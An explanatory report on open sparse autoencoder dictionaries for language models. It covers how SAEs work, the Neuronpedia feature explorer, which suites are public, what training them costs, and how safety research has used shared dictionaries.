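# What open sparse autoencoders and feature explorers contribute to AI safety research

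## What are open sparse autoencoders and feature explorers, and which have been released?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that breaks a language model's internal activity into a large set of separate features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what AI models compute to produce an answer, use SAEs to find out which concepts a model is representing, such as a city or a programming language. The features an SAE has learned make up its dictionary. Since 2024, several developers have published dictionaries for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Feature explorers are websites where people can browse, search and test those features without the hardware to run a model.

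Much of this work has a safety motive. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) introduced Google DeepMind's first public set of dictionaries in *Gemma Scope*. They hope SAEs will eventually help people detect hallucinations, debug unexpected behaviour and prevent deception by autonomous AI agents. They also call SAEs an immature technique, with no agreed way to measure an SAE's quality, and published the dictionaries partly so that people outside industry could work on those open problems.

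### Activations and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and sends them through a stack of layers. Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) explain in an introduction to SAEs for Google that the output of each layer is an activation. For one token at one layer, the activation is a list of numbers. Qwen3-8B, one of the models that Alibaba's Qwen team covers in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), has 36 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list, or about 147,000 numbers for every token.

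Trying to understand a model one neuron at a time mostly fails. A neuron is the unit that produces a single number, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons as often "polysemantic", meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated contexts. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model can represent many more concepts than it has neurons because each concept corresponds to a direction (a pattern across the whole list of numbers) and the directions overlap. On this view, a neuron is hard to interpret because it takes part in many patterns at once.

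If that is right, the goal is to recover the patterns. Lieberum and colleagues think several lines of evidence support this picture for a significant fraction of a model's activations, though not necessarily all of them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation **x**, a list of n numbers, and computes a strength for each of M features, where M is much larger than n. In the notation of Lieberum and colleagues:

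$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{enc}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{enc})$$

The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from those strengths:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{dec}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

Training adjusts the matrices **W** and the offsets **b**. Each column of **W**_dec is the direction of one feature, and the feature's strength determines how much of that direction goes into the rebuilt activation. The function σ sets most strengths to exactly zero.

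Training minimises a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_0$$

The first term of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty of λ for each active feature. Without that penalty, the SAE could reconstruct an activation from a dense mixture of hundreds of features, which would be no easier to interpret than the neurons.

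Designs differ mainly in how they set features to zero. Early SAEs penalised the sum of the feature strengths (an "L1" penalty) instead of the number of active features. Anthropic used this version for Claude 3 Sonnet, as its researchers describe in their online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread. A TopK SAE keeps the K strongest features on every token and drops the rest. Lieberum and colleagues use JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold. Values above the threshold pass unchanged and values below it become zero, so the number of active features can vary from token to token. Because that number changes in jumps, ordinary gradient descent can't use it to adjust the thresholds, so they use an approximate gradient.

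In a toy example, an SAE with six features receives the activation (3.2, 3, 1, 1). Its offsets are all zero and its thresholds are all 1.5. The encoder computes each feature's reading by multiplying the feature's direction by the activation, number by number, and adding up the results.

| Feature | Direction | Encoder's reading | Strength after the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 4.1 | 4.1 |
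| 2 | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 3 | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5) | 0.1 | 0 |
| 5 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1.0 | 0 |
| 6 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1.0 | 0 |

The decoder adds 4.1 times the first direction to 2.1 times the second and gets (3.1, 3.1, 1, 1). The first two numbers are each off by 0.1, so the squared error is 0.02. With a penalty of 0.05 per active feature, the loss is 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12. Using more or fewer of these features would give a higher loss. Also activating features 3 and 4 would reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the penalty for four active features would be 0.20. Keeping only feature 1 would reduce the penalty by 0.05 but raise the squared error to 4.43.

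Suppose that feature 1 is active on text about cats and feature 2 on legal prose. Both raise the first number in the list, so you can't tell from that number alone which kind of text it is, but you can tell from the strengths of the two features. The readings of 1.0 for features 5 and 6 are a side effect of overlapping directions, and the threshold removes them.

The loss doesn't reward features for making sense to people. Researchers hope that sparse features will match concepts, and they often seem to, but researchers need to check each match. Lieberum and colleagues use a separate word, "latent", for a direction that an SAE has learned, to avoid assuming that it is one of the model's own concepts.

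### Terms for describing a dictionary and using it

The width of a dictionary is its number of features. The toy dictionary has six, and Google DeepMind's have between about 16,000 and a million. L0 is the average number of features active on a token, which was two in the toy case. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the reconstruction error divided by the error of always guessing the average activation. An FVU of zero means the reconstruction is perfect, and one means it is no better than that guess. In the toy case, with an average activation of zero, the FVU would be 0.02/21.24, or about 0.1%.

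FVU can be misleading because a small error in the wrong place can have a large effect on the model's output. Lieberum and colleagues therefore prefer to put the rebuilt activation back into the running model and measure how much worse the model gets at predicting the next token. A dictionary with a lower L0 is easier to read but rebuilds activations less accurately by either measure.

An SAE can be applied at several sites within a layer. The residual stream is the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Layers add to it through attention blocks, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately.

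A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it uses sparse features to predict an MLP block's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs an activation. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) explains that once a researcher holds the attention patterns fixed, the direct links between transcoder features are linear, which makes it much easier to work out how much one feature contributed to another. Following these links through a whole model gives an attribution graph, a map of the features that influenced one another on the way to a particular output. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) introduces an open library for making these graphs, which previously required tools from several libraries.

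Some concepts may be spread across layers, in which case a dictionary for a single layer would capture only part of them. For this reason, McDougall and colleagues train two kinds of multi-layer dictionary. A crosscoder rebuilds the activations of several layers from one set of features, and a cross-layer transcoder does the same for the computations of the MLP blocks.

Two other techniques matter for comparison. A probe is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect one known property in the activations, such as whether a prompt is harmful. An SAE needs no labels, which is its main attraction when nobody knows in advance what to look for. Steering means changing a model's output by altering its activations, and in its common form it adds a multiple of a direction **d** to the activation **h**:

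$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}$$

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it. In one *Qwen-Scope* example, a Qwen3 model switched to Chinese partway through answering an English prompt. The team ranked the features by strength, found a Chinese-language feature near the top, suppressed it, and got an answer in English. Steering can also be done without SAEs, for instance by using the average difference between activations on two sets of prompts as the direction.

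### A feature page on Neuronpedia

The main public feature explorer is Neuronpedia. One of its pages shows a feature labeled "references to cats", number 11195 in a dictionary for the layer 12 residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google. The dictionary has 16,384 features, about 82 of which are active on an average token. The cat feature is rare, active on about one in 565 tokens.

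The first evidence for such a label is the top activating texts, the passages on which the feature activated most strongly. Neuronpedia collected these by running 36,864 snippets of 128 tokens each through the model. The page also lists the next tokens that the feature makes more likely, which for this one are "cats", "Cats", "Cat" and other spellings, with "feline" in tenth place.

Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* explains that the site labels a feature by showing its top activating texts to a language model such as GPT-4 and asking what the feature is about. A model can also score the label out of 100, and users can vote on labels or write their own. In one example, GPT-4o mini wrote "references to cats", and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a longer description of the same thing. Labels sometimes agree less well. For a feature about the word "Golden", Neuronpedia shows one label that refers to the Golden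 Gate and three that refer to awards or sports teams.

Visitors can type any text into a test box below the label, and the site runs it through the model and the SAE and shows how strongly the feature responds to each token. The launch post, *Announcing Neuronpedia*, explains that the box is there because top activating texts can mislead. A feature whose strongest examples are all about cats might respond, a little more weakly, to every kind of pet. A visitor could discover this by testing a sentence about a hamster.

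The steering control lets users change a feature as well as watch it. The user picks a feature and a strength, and the site generates text with that feature's direction added to the activations. If turning up the cat feature makes the model talk about cats, the evidence for the label is causal as well as correlational. According to Neuronpedia, users can also set the temperature (how random the output is) and the seed (the starting point for the random choices), which helps others repeat the run.

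Visitors who don't have a feature in mind can search the labels for words, or submit a text and see which features activate most strongly on it.

### Who runs the site

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) recalls that it started as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model, using data and code from OpenAI. For a while it was a game in which players wrote explanations of neurons. They submitted more than 10,000, and half scored higher than GPT-4's. Lin closed the game in early 2024 because it served only one narrow research question, and turned the site towards hosting SAEs for researchers. The code became open source on 31 March 2025, so a research group can now run a private copy with its own SAEs.

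Decode Research runs the site and maintains SAELens, a widely used library for training SAEs. Its fundraising page, Neuronpedia's *Decode*, lists Ashgro Inc as the organisation's host and offers the code and data under the permissive MIT licence. Decode Research's supporters include Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Manifund and Anthropic.

As of October 2026, Neuronpedia held more than five terabytes of activations, labels and other data, and its home page advertised a search over 50 million features. The 50 million figure seems either out of date or incomplete, because Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, counted over 64 million features in the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries alone.

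Neuronpedia has also expanded beyond dictionaries. Its *Introduction* now lists attribution graphs, 8.6 million individual neurons, more than 36,000 attention heads, and natural language autoencoders, which translate an activation directly into English. SAEs are still the largest part of what people can browse there, but judging by the posts on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, most of the main additions since May 2026 have been these other kinds of tools.

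### Which dictionaries are public

Early releases were for small models such as GPT-2 Small. Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher who later helped steer Neuronpedia towards SAEs, published SAEs for all of GPT-2 Small's residual stream layers, and OpenAI also published a set. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) announced the suite of that name on 31 July. A suite is a set of SAEs released together for many layers or model sizes, and Bloom and colleagues regard Gemma Scope as the first large-scale open one. It has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, or more than 2,000 SAEs if versions at different levels of sparsity are included.

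Llama Scope, from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, did the same for a Meta model. The interpretability company Goodfire then released sparse autoencoders for two Llama models in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. A dash in the table marks an unconfirmed detail.

| Suite | Date | Models | Layers and sites | Widths | Training data | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
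| OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, hosted by Neuronpedia | 2024 | GPT-2 Small | – | – | – | – |
| Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues | July 2024 | Gemma 2 2B, 9B, 27B | All layers of 2B and 9B at three sites (residual stream, attention, MLP); three layers of 27B; transcoders for 2B | 16K to 1M | Text of the kind used to pretrain Gemma 1 (not public) | CC-BY-4.0 |
| Llama Scope, as listed by He and colleagues | October 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | All layers, three sites, plus transcoders | 32K, 128K | SlimPajama (public) | – |
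| Goodfire's Llama dictionaries, Goodfire | – | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | – | – | – | – |
| Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues | December 2025 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B, each in a base and a chat version | All layers, three sites, plus transcoders; crosscoders on four layers; cross-layer transcoders for 270M and 1B | 16K and 256K on all layers, up to 1M on four | Text of the kind used to pretrain Gemma 3 (not public); chat data for the chat versions | CC-BY-4.0 |
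| Qwen-Scope, *Qwen-Scope* | April–May 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | All layers, residual stream only | 32K to 128K | In-house pretraining data | Qwen's own |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE, He and colleagues | June 2026 (paper) | Chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, 4B, 8B | All layers of 1.7B and 4B at three sites; layers 0–8 of 8B, residual stream only | 16K, 65K | FineWeb-Edu (public) | – |

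The suite in the last row may not be public yet. He et al. present it as a public release, but in a footnote to the June paper they promise the code and weights "in the coming months", and Neuronpedia's list of releases does not include it.

Gemma Scope 2 is the broadest of these releases. It is also the most useful for testing SAEs themselves, because for some settings it includes repeat training runs that start from different random seeds. Comparing runs that differ only in the seed shows how much of a dictionary depends on chance. Qwen-Scope covers fewer sites but includes larger models, up to 35 billion parameters.

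Since then, most new dictionaries have been released one at a time. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) lists 14 recent additions to Neuronpedia, including dictionaries for Gemma 4 31B, Olmo 3 32B and Qwen3 32B. Each covers a single layer near the middle of its model. Three of the 14 come from Qwen-Scope, whose download covers every layer of seven Qwen models. Visitors to Neuronpedia can browse only one layer from each of three of those models. Anyone who needs the other layers or models has to run the dictionaries on their own hardware.

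Few models with more than about 35 billion parameters have public dictionaries. Llama 3.3 70B is one exception, with a dictionary from Goodfire. The largest model with a public dictionary appears to be DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* announced two open SAEs for it. Goodfire's later *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes collecting three billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, and using them to explore the model's concepts and steer it in mid-reasoning. Neuronpedia lists no dictionary for that model or for Kimi K3, which at 2.8 trillion parameters was the largest open-weight model in July 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026).

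A provider can also withdraw a hosted tool, while researchers can keep using weights they have downloaded. Goodfire used to offer a chat interface where visitors could adjust a Llama model's features, but a February 2026 notice on the company's *Understanding and steering Llama 3* marks the interface and its API as deprecated.

### Dictionaries that stay private

OpenAI has trained SAEs on GPT-4, and Anthropic has trained them on Claude 3 Sonnet. Both models are closed, so outsiders can use them only through the developer's service and can't see their activations. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) marks both sets of SAEs as closed too. Anthropic found millions of features in Sonnet. In the best-known demonstration, *Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model's replies began to focus on the bridge. Anthropic's interpretability team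 was still publishing on SAEs in June 2026, in *Circuits Updates* (2026).

Google DeepMind sits somewhere in between. Both of its public suites cover Gemma, its open-weight family, and neither covers Gemini, its closed one.

Outsiders could do little with a published dictionary alone, because an SAE takes activations as its input. Somebody with the full Claude dictionary but no access to Claude's activations could read the feature labels but could not test a feature on a new sentence. Anthropic published feature dashboards for some of its SAEs, and Neuronpedia's pages are based on that design. Neuronpedia added a box for testing features on new text, which works only because the site can run the model.

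## How much work and computing does a shared dictionary save?

Anyone with enough hardware can train an SAE on an open-weight model, so one way to value a published dictionary is by the cost of training another. Training one for a single layer of a mid-sized model usually takes a few hundred dollars of computing or less. Covering all the layers costs about $10,000 to $100,000, depending on how many versions of each dictionary the group wants, and renting disk space for the activations can cost more than the computing.

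### What Google DeepMind spent

Gemma Scope used over 20% of the computing that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. Lieberum and colleagues trained each dictionary on 4 to 16 billion tokens, using the most tokens for the widest. They stored about 20 pebibytes (22,500 terabytes) of activations.

The team also had trouble feeding data to the chips fast enough. A language model takes in one integer per token, whereas an SAE for Gemma 2 9B takes in 3,584 numbers and processes them quickly because it is so shallow. Training one SAE at full speed meant reading more than a gibibyte per second from disk. The team built shared servers so that several training jobs could read the same stream of data. People who download the suite avoid both this engineering work and the computing.

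For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes, roughly five times as much, and trained over a trillion parameters in total. Its multi-layer dictionaries are expensive for a structural reason. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. It needs separate decoder weights for each layer it writes to, so a model with L layers needs this many blocks of decoder weights:

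$$1 + 2 + \dots + L = \frac{L(L+1)}{2}$$

With 26 layers, there are 351 blocks, compared with 26 for ordinary transcoders with the same number of features per layer. The number of parameters and the computation needed by a naive implementation therefore grow with the square of the number of layers.

McDougall and colleagues avoided most of the extra computing with sparse kernels, code that skips the features that are inactive on a token, so the computing required grew only roughly linearly. The weights still had to fit in memory, so the team split them across many chips. They also built each multi-layer dictionary from finished single-layer ones, leaving out features that closely matched one already taken from an earlier layer. Multi-layer dictionaries still took much more computing resources to train than single-layer ones, which is probably why the public cross-layer transcoders cover only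 the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

### What one dictionary costs

Lieberum and colleagues give enough detail to work out the cost of a single dictionary. With 131,000 features, one batch of 4,096 tokens took 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips, an older generation of Google's AI hardware. For 8 billion tokens:

$$\frac{8 \times 10^9}{4{,}096} \times 0.045\ \text{s} \approx 88{,}000\ \text{s} \approx 24\ \text{hours}$$

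Eight TPUv3 chips have about the same peak speed as one Nvidia H100 GPU, so the same job should take about 24 hours on one H100. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, it would cost about $73.

The group also has to run Gemma to produce the activations. A language model performs about two operations per parameter for every token it reads, so processing 8 billion tokens with a 9-billion-parameter model takes about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations. An H100 running at half its peak speed would need about 81 hours, which would cost about $240. This brings the total cost of the dictionary to a little over $300.

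Training times reported in several recent papers fall on both sides of this estimate. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports about 13 minutes on one H100 for a small SAE trained on 50 million tokens. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports about 12 hours for 1.5 billion tokens. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports the longest times, all on the A100, the H100's predecessor. A single layer took 116 hours for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 352 hours for a slightly smaller one. At $3 an hour, these runs would cost from 65 cents to about $1,100.

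Testing dictionaries can take more computing than training them. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports using about 84 H100-hours to train 16 SAEs on language models, then 500 to 650 hours to benchmark them at many stages of training. Few users would need so many tests, and Gemma Scope comes with results on standard measures, so its users can skip the basic ones.

### What a full suite costs

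Suppose a group wants a 131,000-feature dictionary for each of the three sites in all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, or 126 dictionaries in total. Each is trained on 8 billion tokens, no run fails, and the group rents H100s that operate at half their peak speed. The assumed prices are round numbers, $3 per H100-hour and $20 per terabyte of cloud storage per month, and the totals scale directly with them.

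| Job | H100-hours | Computing cost | Activations to store | Storage cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dictionary, training only | 24 | $73 | 110 TB | $2,200 |
| Running Gemma 2 9B on 8 billion tokens | 81 | $240 | – | – |
| 126 dictionaries, training only | 3,100 | $9,200 | 14,000 TB | $280,000 |
| The same at five levels of sparsity | 15,400 | $46,000 | 14,000 TB | $280,000 |
| All of Gemma Scope | 35,000 | $106,000 | 22,500 TB | $450,000 |

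The last row is based on a fifth of GPT-3's training compute, assuming that training took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. None of the rows include salaries, evaluation or the trial runs needed to find good settings. By the same arithmetic, storing the 110 petabytes for Gemma Scope 2 would cost $2.2 million a month.

The computing costs less than readers might expect from the phrase "20% of GPT-3". Storage makes the total cost high, at least for a group that copies Google DeepMind's method on rented disks.

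Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. They expected this to hold in general, although the exact numbers depend on the model and the infrastructure. At the assumed cloud prices, however, storage becomes more expensive after about three days, because storing the activations for one site costs about $73 a day and regenerating them costs $240.

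The most likely explanation is that Google owns its disks. If hard drives cost $15 per terabyte and last five years, keeping 110 terabytes for a month costs about $27, excluding power and servers, which is roughly a ninth of the cost of regeneration. The estimate for regeneration may also be too low, since running a model at half of peak speed while saving its activations takes careful engineering. At a tenth of peak speed, regeneration would cost $1,200, and renting storage for up to 16 days would be cheaper.

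A group without its own disks would therefore do better to regenerate the activations. In the worst case, it would rerun the whole model for each of the 126 dictionaries, adding about $31,000 for a total of $40,000.

Running the model takes up a smaller share of the computing when the dictionary is wider. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that producing activations from Mistral-7B took about 25 times as long as training a variant of an SAE on them. For Gemma 2 9B, the estimates above imply a ratio of about 27 at 16,000 features, but only 3 at 131,000.

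### What university groups can afford

A group with eight H100s could train the 126 dictionaries in 16 days if it already had the activations. Matching all of Gemma Scope would keep the same machines running continuously for six months. Well-equipped university groups could manage the 16-day run, but most could not manage the six-month one.

Some groups work with much less computing. In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries at the University of Milan-Bicocca and the London School of Economics on eight AMD GPUs that the cloud company Nscale provided. The largest model they studied had a billion parameters. Training one dictionary per layer for that model, at one site and on a billion tokens each, took about 12.5 × 10¹⁸ operations in total. Gemma Scope took about 5,000 times as many.

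A shared dictionary can save researchers from training their own. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) at the University of Virginia looked for features that make a model reason step by step without being told to. They studied one layer in each of six models. For four of them, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, they used ready-made dictionaries from Goodfire and Gemma Scope 2. They found no public dictionaries for the other two, both small Qwen3 models, so they trained their own with an open library's default settings. These dictionaries also worked. When the prompt asked for a direct answer, strengthening five features in the smaller Qwen model raised its accuracy on grade-school maths problems from 8% to 61%.

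A shared dictionary is a convenience for a study of one layer in a small model. It probably mattered more for the 70B model, because running a model that large on billions of tokens takes several times as much computing as running Gemma 2 9B.

A shared dictionary saves the most when work spans many layers. Before researchers can trace a computation through a whole model with an attribution graph, they need transcoders for every layer. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes the computing needed to train SAEs as a major barrier to their wider use, since researchers have to repeat the training for each layer and often for several sites. It notes that this can limit SAEs to some layers or models.

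Universities sometimes produce suites, as Fudan did with Llama Scope. But all of these groups had enough hardware to train something, so they are weak evidence of what a typical university group can train.

### Cheaper ways to train

Newer training methods reduce the value of a ready-made suite, because they make it easier to produce another. Ghilardi and colleagues start from a simple account of the cost. If A is the computing needed to generate the activations, T is the computing needed to train one dictionary, and L is the number of layers, then covering every layer at one site costs

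$$A + L\,T$$

Neighbouring layers tend to have similar activations, so Ghilardi and colleagues sort the layers into G groups and train one dictionary per group, which reduces the compute needed to A + GT. They measure the angles between different layers' activations and group only layers for which those angles are small.

Researchers tested sharing one dictionary across each group of layers on three Pythia research models. Sharing cut total computing by 42.5% for the smallest model and by 53.7% for the largest, where six groups were enough. The fraction of variance unexplained rose by about 0.015, and automatic labels for the features were about as accurate as before. Training a smaller dictionary for every layer with the same reduced amount of computing gave worse reconstructions than sharing. It is not yet known whether the savings hold for larger models and other model families.

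Layer-wise transfer uses the same similarity by reusing the weights of one layer's dictionary for another layer. In earlier work, Ghilardi and other colleagues found that this works from earlier layers to later ones and from later layers to earlier ones.

Another approach is to use less data. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) kept the total amount of training fixed and varied the number of distinct activations, replaying a small set many times. Quality rose quickly as that number grew, then levelled off. In their longest runs, of 1.28 billion tokens on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a dictionary with 16,000 features needed only 20 to 40 million distinct activations, and one with 128,000 features needed 160 to 320 million. Across their main experiments, the method reduced storage by a factor of 4 to 64, depending on the dictionary's width and the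 length of the run.

Koriagin and colleagues found that, once training is long enough, the number of stored activations needed depends only weakly on its length. If that still holds at 8 billion tokens, 320 million activations would be enough for each dictionary in the Gemma 2 9B example. They would take up 4.6 terabytes per site, which fits on one large hard drive, and the cloud bill for all 126 sites would fall from $280,000 a month to about $12,000. Generating the activations would take about three H100-hours instead of 81. The training itself would still cost about $9,200.

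Training a dictionary on less data saves computing, but it can produce different features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with versions trained on 500 million. The SAEs trained on less data had nearly the same reconstruction quality and sometimes did better on several other tests, but their features were mostly different. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features closely matched a feature in the 500-million-token version after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. A group that trains its own dictionary on less data may get a useful tool, but it can't assume that its features are the ones other researchers have described.

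### Labels, hosting and teaching

A new dictionary comes without labels, and a million features are too many to label by hand. In July 2024 the non-profit research group EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features automatically would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) later estimated that writing labels with Llama 3.1 70B costs $200 per million features.

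Checking the labels is much more expensive. Paulo and colleagues compared several ways to score a label, and asked people to rate how well 81 of the labels fitted their texts. The table scales the cost of each method to a million features, with 100 example texts per feature. A correlation of 1 would mean that a method ranked the labels exactly as people did.

| Scoring method | What it tests | Cost with Llama 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Correlation with human ratings |
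|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Can a model use the label to pick out the texts that activate the feature? | $5,900 | $55,000 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Can it tell whether the right tokens are highlighted? | $6,800 | $62,000 | 0.69 |
| Simulation, cheapest version | Can it predict the feature's strength on each token? | $36,000 | $315,000 | 0.60 |

A fourth method, which only measures how similar the label is to each text, costs about $500 per million features, but its scores had a correlation of 0.32 with human ratings.

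At these 2024 prices, labeling Gemma Scope's 30 million features would cost about $6,000. Scoring all the labels by detection with Llama would cost about $176,000, which is more than the estimated cost of computing for the whole suite. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), a much smaller project, reports spending about $50 on 540 features, of which $45 went to scoring. Sharing labels therefore saves the most when the scores are shared too. Paulo and colleagues worked with Neuronpedia to release their labels for several Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B dictionaries.

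Neuronpedia runs the models on its own servers, so researchers can call its tools from their own code without a GPU. They can find out in a few minutes whether a dictionary has a promising feature before deciding to download anything. The tools are also practical for teaching, because students need only an ordinary laptop. Google DeepMind published a tutorial alongside the first Gemma Scope, and Neuronpedia's staff helped make educational materials for the second.

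### What users still have to pay for

Research beyond what a website offers requires running the model. A team that wants to search 100,000 conversations for a feature has to run them all through the model first. The dictionaries can also take up too much memory. Ghilardi and colleagues calculate that a dictionary for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 times as many features as the layer's activations have dimensions, contains about 1.07 billion parameters. Loading one for each of the model's 32 layers would mean holding 34 billion parameters in memory, more than four times as many as the model itself has.

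Users also need to check the labels that matter to their argument. *SAGE* (2025) argues that labels written in a single pass often lack empirical testing and miss features that respond to several distinct patterns. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the examples with the strongest activations tended to be too narrow, while labels based on the whole range could be too vague. They also found features that make sense only in terms of what they cause the model to write, which a label based on the input text would miss. If a safety study depends on only five features, researchers can and should test all five by hand.

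A dictionary may also fit a new subject badly. When Paulo and colleagues ran a large Gemma Scope dictionary on 10 million tokens of general web text, 15% of its features never activated. On text closer to the dictionary's training data, only 1% never did. A dictionary can evidently learn many features specific to its training text, so a group studying medical records or an unusual programming language may need to train the dictionary further on its own material.

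Fine-tuned models raise a similar problem, since fine-tuning changes the activations. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* notes that training a new suite for every fine-tuned model may be prohibitively expensive, but reports that SAEs for the middle layers of base models worked surprisingly well on the chat versions. McDougall and colleagues took advantage of this for Gemma Scope 2 by training the base model's dictionaries further on conversations, using real users' prompts and Gemma's own replies. A group with its own fine-tuned Gemma could do the same, which would require some training but much less than starting from scratch.

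## What safety research has been done with shared dictionaries?

Researchers have used shared dictionaries to study why models make things up, why they refuse requests, how classifiers pick up biases, and what models have learned to conceal. Most of this work is on small Gemma and Llama models. In several of the best-known studies, a simpler method could probably have found the main effect, and the dictionary helped break that effect into parts. Tracing a computation through a whole model is the main exception, because it needs a dictionary for every layer.

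### How many studies use them

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies of SAEs in language processing, with a cutoff of 12 October 2026. At least 64 used existing dictionaries, presumably mostly public ones, and made their main contribution elsewhere. Safety or alignment was the main topic of 17 studies: two from 2024, six from 2025 and nine from 2026.

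Few researchers use existing dictionaries to trace how one part of a computation depends on another. In the survey, seven studies did this, while 55 used the dictionaries to edit a model or build a system and 18 used them for prediction. Some studies fall into more than one of these groups.

The experiments that Lamsiyah and colleagues examine most closely often use Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B or Llama 3.1 8B, all of which have dictionaries in Gemma Scope or Llama Scope. Which dictionaries are released can also affect how an experiment is done. In one benchmark for steering a Llama model's output language, the SAE methods could use only five layers because the other layers had no dictionary.

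Citations are a poor guide to how much researchers use a suite. The survey describes several experiments with Gemma Scope, but its bibliography omits the Gemma Scope paper. Its bibliography also omits two of the studies described below, on hallucination and concealed knowledge. Download counts can overstate use, since one project may download the same file many times.

We also can't tell from these counts what would have happened without the releases. Some researchers would have trained their own dictionaries, which takes little compute for a single layer. Others would have used probes or studied a different model. McDougall and colleagues say they were encouraged to release a second Gemma Scope by the quality of the research that the first one enabled, but they are judging their own project.

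Some users of the dictionaries also helped build them. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda helped build Gemma Scope and co-authored the hallucination and concealed-knowledge studies. The lead authors did both studies in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, which pairs junior researchers with experienced mentors. It is more informative to ask what each study needed the dictionary for than whether its authors were outsiders.

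### Hallucination and "known entity" features

A model asked about an unfamiliar person may decline to answer or invent something. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used Gemma Scope to look for features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B that influence which of these happens. They repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope.

They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and tested the model on facts about each one. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and dropped the cases in between. At every layer, they then recorded which features were active on the last token of each name.

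For each feature j and entity type t, they compared how often the feature was active on unknown and known entities. They ranked the features by their worst result across the four types:

$$s_j = \min_t \left( f_{j,t}^{\text{unknown}} - f_{j,t}^{\text{known}} \right)$$

For example, a feature active on 90% of unknown players and 5% of known ones scores 0.85 for players. If it scores only 0.1 for songs, its overall score is 0.1. This rules out features that work for only one type of entity. The researchers also dropped features active on more than 2% of random tokens, and ran the same search in reverse to find features that mark known entities.

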